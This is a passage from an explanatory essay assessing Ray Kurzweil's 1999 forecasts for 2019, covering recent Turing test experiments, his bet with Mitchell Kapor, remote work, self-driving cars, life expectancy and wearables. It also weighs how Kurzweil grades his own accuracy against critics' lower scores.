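Judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person almost three times out of four. The extra ten minutes in the long games don't seem to have helped them, because LLaMa scored 56% in both the short and long games. But some judges were easy to fool, since even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, got 23% in the short games and 17% in the long ones. Most judges made small talk, and they tended to take typos and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concluded that the test increasingly measures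 "humanlikeness" rather than intelligence.

These games were much easier for the machine than the test Kurzweil had in mind. The 2019 chapter mentions the judge's sophistication and the interview's length as criteria. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the full rules of his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass by 2029. Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

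A Finnish experiment from May 2026 came closer to the required length. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran 36 games in Finnish with no time limit, each lasting 30 to 100 minutes. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, partly because it had been trained on far less Finnish than English. They also had the model write its own persona prompt, so that no researcher had to work out how to make it seem human. The judges' final choices were correct in 17 games and wrong in 16, and they were undecided in the other three.

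The paper counted this as a pass because the judges did not do significantly better than chance. That is a lenient criterion with only 36 games, because the results are compatible with judges being right anywhere from about 30% to 65% of the time. The questioning was also less thorough than the length of the games suggests, since a judge asked only about five questions on average and also had to answer another player's questions.

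The judges' accuracy varied with their methods, which supports Kurzweil's demand for sophisticated judges. Those who relied on slang and grammar were wrong more often than right, because the model wrote convincing colloquial Finnish. Judges did better when they probed for known weaknesses of language models. A panel of experts with two hours per candidate would presumably do more such probing.

Kurzweil's description of 2019 therefore fits 2026 better than it fitted 2019. Reports of machines passing the Turing test are now prevalent, and nobody has yet run the version he and Kapor agreed on. In October 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave an 85% chance that a computer would pass that version before 2030, in response to Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.

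### Schools and meetings

Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 software would do most of the teaching, while human teachers served mainly as mentors and often lived far from their students. He also thought people would rarely use paper books and most working adults would spend the majority of their time learning. None of this had happened by then. *How Futurists Got The Future All Wrong* cites a 2021 survey in which 65% of American adults had read a printed book in the past year. It also gives a figure of 50 to 70 hours of training a year for US workers, about 3% of a full-time job.

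In 2019 no software could teach by conversation the way Kurzweil imagined. Chatbots can now explain most school subjects at whatever level a student asks for, but children still spend their days in classrooms with human teachers. Schools also do things that better explanations don't replace, such as looking after children while their parents work, making them practise things they would rather avoid, and letting them see their friends.

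The forecast that most meetings "do not require physical proximity" is ambiguous. By 2019 most meetings could take place remotely, because office workers already had laptops with cameras and fast enough connections, but most did not. The forecast was therefore true only if it was about what was possible. Then the pandemic closed offices and schools. Zoom had at most about 10 million meeting participants a day in December 2019, and 300 million in April 2020. School closures kept about 1.5 billion students at home, and many had lessons by video. For a few months, Kurzweil's forecasts about remote meetings and remote classes were both true in many countries.

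The technology had hardly changed in those four months, but meeting in person had become dangerous or illegal, and everybody switched at once. Before that, one person's preference for video calls made little difference if colleagues expected to meet in a conference room, and a school couldn't easily teach remotely while parents needed somewhere to send their children. Faster chips don't reduce most of these obstacles, and a forecaster who looks only at what a device can do will miss them.

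Some of the change lasted where it suited people. The economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis estimate that Americans worked from home on about 7% of paid workdays in 2019, about 60% in May 2020 and a little over a quarter since 2023. Schools mostly went back to classrooms as soon as they could. Armstrong's grading covered only 2019, so neither forecast gets credit for what happened in 2020.

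### Roads, homes and health

Kurzweil wrote that automated driving systems "have now been installed in nearly all roads" and that people could no longer drive themselves on highways. In 2019, the only notable public robotaxi service was Waymo's in suburban Phoenix, and most of its cars still had a safety driver. Waymo gave more than 14 million rides in 2025, but human drivers still do nearly all the driving, and no country has banned them from highways. Kurzweil assumed that engineers would build much of the system into the road. They put it in the car instead, which avoids rebuilding highways but requires each car to handle road conditions without that help.

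Kurzweil was closer to the truth about local roads, where he said the system would stay on in the background and take over to prevent accidents. Automatic emergency braking does a limited version of this, and many new cars had it by 2019. He expected "very few transportation accidents", but road crashes still kill more than a million people a year.

He also predicted that household robots for "cleaning and other chores" would be ubiquitous and reliable. By 2019 iRobot had sold more than 25 million robots, mostly Roomba vacuum cleaners, but the world has around two billion households and the Roomba does only one chore. Vacuuming suits robots because they can bump into furniture and try again. Folding laundry or clearing a table requires handling different objects each time without breaking them, and robots that can do this are still rare in homes.

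Kurzweil's forecast for life expectancy, "over one hundred", was the furthest off of his medical predictions. Life expectancy in the United States was about 79 years in 2019 and again in 2024, after falling during the pandemic. Kurzweil expected scientists to understand the processes behind ageing, cancer and heart disease, and treatments to follow. But scientists can understand a disease without being able to cure it, and testing a drug takes years because researchers have to wait to see what happens to patients. Even a cure for every cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy, since most of the people it saved would be old and would soon die of something else. Raising life expectancy above one hundred would probably require slowing ageing itself, which nobody has shown to be possible in humans.

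Kurzweil's best medical forecast was about wearable health monitors. He predicted that monitors in watches, jewellery and clothing would be widely used and would diagnose "both acute and chronic health conditions". In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 21% of American adults said they regularly wore a smartwatch or fitness tracker. Most of these devices counted steps and measured heart rate, although the Apple Watch could already detect signs of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. US regulators have since cleared watch features that check for signs of sleep apnoea and high blood pressure. These features alert the wearer to a possible problem, which a doctor still has to confirm.

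## How Kurzweil defends his record

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded his forecasts for 2009, years before the ones for 2019 could be graded. He counted 147 forecasts in the 2009 chapter and judged 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He calls a forecast "essentially correct" if he expects it to come true a few years late. Adding those 12 to the 115 gives 127 out of 147, or 86%, which has become the usual figure for his accuracy.

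He doesn't seem to have published a similar grading of the 2019 chapter. The publisher's summary of *The Singularity Is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024) says that his predictions "have largely come true", but the only 1999 prediction it mentions is that AI would reach human level by 2029. When Science Friday asked him that year whether the previous 20 years had gone as he expected, he brought up the same forecast. He recalled a conference at Stanford where about a thousand people agreed it would happen, but not within 30 years.

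Kurzweil graded himself higher before he arrived at 86%. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven forecasts for 2009 that looked wrong, and Kurzweil replied that he had made 108. According to IEEE Spectrum, he called 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, for a total of 102, or 94%. By October he was counting 147 forecasts, and the number he called partially correct had risen from 3 to 17. To his credit, he lowered his score after a closer look. But his two counts of the same chapter that year differ by 39 forecasts, so the percentage depends heavily on how he divides the chapter into separate forecasts.

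The figure then spread without its context. Luu quotes Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis, who wrote of a "stunning 86% accuracy rate" on the 147 predictions Kurzweil had made "since the 1990's". The 147 came from a single chapter about a date ten years ahead, and Kurzweil had made many other predictions. Kurzweil repeated the figure in an interview with Fortune (2017), adding that 78% had been right to the exact year.

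### The rules behind the 86%

Kurzweil's most important rule is that a short delay shouldn't count as a failure. He argues that his forecasts were "specified by decades" rather than years. In a reply to a critic at Forbes, reprinted in *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012), he set the limit for the 2009 forecasts at 2010 or 2011. He graded as essentially correct his forecast that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. Kurzweil imagined somebody at a desk, counted the phone, camera, music player, headset, computer and printer, and got "close to a dozen". He expected the count to reach a dozen within a couple of years, because processors were getting several cores and he counted each core as a computer.

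When he published these grades in October 2010, most of the extra time had not yet passed, so grading a prediction "essentially correct" was partly a forecast. He also defended his prediction of a supercomputer as fast as the brain by saying it was off by only a few years. IBM's Sequoia reached that speed in 2012, just outside the limit he gave to Forbes.

Kurzweil also holds that "common" does not mean universal. He had forecast that translating telephones would be commonly used in 2009, and the first popular translation apps for smartphones came out that year. He conceded that one could argue about how common they were, but pointed out that he hadn't written "ubiquitous". The distinction is reasonable, though his threshold for "common" is very low. To defend his forecast that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, he cited analysts who expected one new type to reach 6% of the semiconductor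 market by 2015.

He also reads product categories broadly. He had forecast that most portable computers would not have keyboards, and he graded this correct by counting music players, cameras and game players as portable computers. He justified this by saying that the full passage describes devices that make phone calls, access the web and give directions. Most cameras and music players of 2009 did none of these things. As evidence that computers were "commonly embedded in clothing", he cited jackets with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets.

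Kurzweil complains that critics pick out the failures. In Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil responds to Newsweek*, he objected to a Newsweek sidebar that listed three of his forecasts for 2009 as accurate and a larger number as false. He is right that such a list can't show how often he was wrong. The complaint doesn't apply to Armstrong's panels, which graded whole chapters.

Finally, Kurzweil wrote that "perhaps my most important predictions are implicit in my exponential graphs". He told Forbes that his forecasts of capacity and price-performance had been "very accurate", but in 2019 $1,000 bought only about a hundredth of the computing power he had forecast. He also limits the law of accelerating returns to information technologies. Although razors went from one blade to two to four, he doesn't expect the number of blades to grow exponentially, because shavers "are not (yet) an information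 technology".

That limit would excuse his medical forecasts if he had not declared in the same document that medicine had just become an information technology. He said researchers could read genomes and test treatments on "biological simulators" whose scale and precision doubled every year. *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (Hopewell, 2026) describes how he still relied on simulators in his 2024 book. The book predicts that by around 2030 the most diligent people will reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year of life expectancy for every year that passes. In interviews in 2026 he put the date at 2032.

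### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil's fullest argument about predictions that come true late concerns his bet with Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) puts the stake at $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins. In a film that Kurzweil made, an AI character called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and Kapor collects, but she passes in 2033. Kurzweil accepts that Kapor would have won the bet, but asks whose vision of the future would have been correct. As Kurzweil sees it, Kapor is implying that the machine will take centuries, if it ever happens, rather than an extra four years.

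This is a good argument against somebody who thinks a machine will never pass. A forecaster who is off by four years has understood the world much better than one who is off by centuries. But Kapor bet only that no computer would pass by 2029, so anyone who expected one to pass in 2033 should have taken his side. Kurzweil has also given a reason to care about a delay of a few years. He says he began studying trends because most inventors fail through bad timing. IEEE Spectrum made the same point about businesses that might have invested in self-driving cars or speech translation because of his dates.

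Neither Kurzweil nor Kapor has won the bet yet. Only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, will count, according to the forecasting page *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor*. That excludes the university experiments in which judges have mistaken chatbots for people. In *Has AI Succeeded*, Rapaport (2026) says opinion is divided on whether language models have passed the Turing test and on whether passing would show intelligence.

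Kurzweil has not tried to win by lowering the standard for the Turing test. When a chatbot posing as a Ukrainian boy made headlines in 2014, he posted a transcript to show how poor it was and predicted a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be* (2014). His position looks strong, since forecasters answering Barnett's question gave him an 85% chance. The remaining difficulty may be more in making a machine seem human than in making it capable, because a machine that answers too fast or knows too much gives itself away. Wink, a reader of the 2024 book, took from it that AI now has to "play dumb" to pass as a person.

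### Applying his rules to 2019

Kurzweil hasn't graded the 2019 chapter, so nobody knows how he would mark it. Two forecasts that were false as written, that keyboards would be rare and that life expectancy would be over one hundred, can illustrate how his rules might apply.

How much extra time to allow is unclear. Kurzweil allowed two extra years for ten-year forecasts, and in the Ramona example he wanted credit for a 27-year forecast that was four years late. At those proportions, a 20-year forecast would get three or four extra years, so the deadline for the 2019 chapter would be 2022 or 2023.

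The forecast that keyboards would be rare can be defended without allowing extra time. If watches, earbuds, speakers and cameras all count as computers, only a small share of the computers in use in 2019 had a physical keyboard. Phones have on-screen keyboards, but in 2010 Kurzweil gave the iPad as an example of a computer without a keyboard, beside a caption explaining that its screen could become one. By his rules, "keyboards are rare" is therefore correct. But the broader prediction was that people would mostly talk and gesture to their computers, and it failed because in 2019 they were typing on touchscreens.

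Kurzweil can't defend his life expectancy prediction in the same way. He gave a number, "over one hundred", rather than a word like "common" or "routine" that can be interpreted generously. Americans' life expectancy was still only about 79 in 2024, after the extra time had run out. A defender could redefine life expectancy to include all the medical progress that a child born in 2019 might benefit from, but then the forecast would be correct only if later forecasts about medicine were correct too. Kurzweil could also explain the miss by saying that medicine became an information technology later than he expected, but the prediction would still be wrong.

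His rules therefore help most with loosely worded predictions, such as those containing "routinely" or "widely". They would make almost no difference to predictions that contain a number or a word like "fully".

### Exchanges with critics

Rennie's main objection in IEEE Spectrum is that most of the forecasts have so many loopholes that "they border on the unfalsifiable". His example is a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, this was false. If Kurzweil meant only that phones and other small devices would take over many of a computer's jobs, this was already happening when he said it, since smartphones were on sale. Rennie also found it hard to accept Kurzweil's complaints about "myopic" readings, because Kurzweil's own defences depend on the exact wording.

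Kurzweil's reply to IEEE Spectrum emphasised the word "foolproof", which an editor had inserted and for which the magazine apologised. His better answer is the long grading itself, which Rennie wrote had not yet come out. It shows that his forecasts can be proved wrong under his own rules. He marked self-driving cars wrong, and in *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* he stood by that grade because the technology was still experimental, although Google's cars had by then driven more than 200,000 miles. But the example also suggests that he judged a forecast by whether the technology had moved beyond the experimental stage, which is a much easier standard to meet than common use.

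In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment", because the volunteers gave him 42%, less than half of the 86% he gave himself. Armstrong also allowed extra time, so that can't explain the gap.

Bad luck in choosing forecasts can't easily explain it either. Armstrong graded ten random paragraphs himself and, treating every possible success rate as equally likely beforehand, calculated about a 1% chance that Kurzweil's true rate was 86% or higher. When he changed two doubtful paragraphs to "true", the chance rose to only 6%. The calculation allows for an unlucky sample but assumes that Armstrong read the paragraphs correctly.

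Kurzweil doesn't seem to have answered Armstrong directly. His best reply would be the one he gave to Alex Knapp of Forbes, that a critic who calls a forecast false may not know what is already in use. That could plausibly be true of volunteers grading medical or military technology. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested showing the assessors Kurzweil's evidence to see how many changed their grades, but nobody appears to have done so.

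Better information would not have settled at least one of the disagreements. Kurzweil had predicted that people would create most text by dictating it. Knapp called this "not even close", while Kurzweil graded it partially correct because many people dictated messages to their phones. Both could agree on how many people did so and still disagree about the grade, because the prediction was that most text would be dictated, and Kurzweil's defense was only that many people dictated some.

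### Late, slow or wrong

Some of Kurzweil's readers think his forecasts for 2019 are right apart from the dates. They suggest either that everything happens ten years later than he said or that everything takes twice as long. A commenter on Armstrong's 2020 results gave the first explanation a 15% chance of being right and the second 25%. Armstrong expected no consistent pattern, just some forecasts that were right, some premature and some wrong.

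In one version, the predictions come true ten years late; in the other, they take twice as long. Both start from the suggestion that the 2009 chapter was mostly true by 2019. The evidence offered for this was a thread on another forum, which couldn't have distinguished the two versions because a ten-year forecast that takes twice as long is also ten years late. The versions differ only for the later chapters.

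| Explanation | What to expect by 2029 | What to expect by 2039 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years late | The 2019 chapter is mostly true | The 2029 chapter is mostly true, and a computer passes the Turing test |
| Half the expected speed | The world is halfway between the 2009 and 2019 chapters | The 2019 chapter is mostly true, but the 2029 chapter has to wait until 2059 |
| No common delay | Most forecasts about conversation are true, but keyboards and human teachers remain | $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing, but life expectancy is still well below one hundred |

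(The last row assumes that the trends of 2026 continue.)

Hardware has improved at roughly half the speed Kurzweil predicted. At that rate, his twenty yearly doublings would take 40 years, so a $1,000 computer would match the human brain's computing power in 2039, close to the 2036 that recent prices suggest. For the prediction to come true only ten years late, price-performance would have to double about every eleven months from the start of 2025 to the end of 2029, roughly twice as fast as it has been doubling.

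Progress in language software fits neither a general ten-year delay nor half speed. People were forming relationships with chatbots by 2019, as Kurzweil had forecast, and computers that converse like an assistant came only a few years late. If a computer passes the test he agreed with Kapor by 2029, it will do so ten years earlier than a general ten-year delay would predict and thirty years earlier than half speed would. *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (itmania.hu, September 2026) reports that Kurzweil is sticking to his forecast for about 2029.

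Medicine, by contrast, is progressing too slowly to fit either half speed or a ten-year delay. At half speed, American life expectancy would have to reach one hundred by 2039, a rise of 21 years in the fifteen years after 2024. With a ten-year delay, it would have to rise by the same amount in five years. No single adjustment to his dates fits all three areas, because software is near his dates, hardware is perhaps 17 years behind and life expectancy has hardly moved.

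Armstrong thought it would be interesting to grade the chapter again in 2029 and 2039. He expected the score to rise, because most of the forecasts would stay true once they came true. A higher score would therefore not show that Kurzweil had merely been early. The new assessors would have to compare the results subject by subject, since a few years of progress in AI could raise the score a lot even if people still typed and drove, and life expectancy had barely changed.
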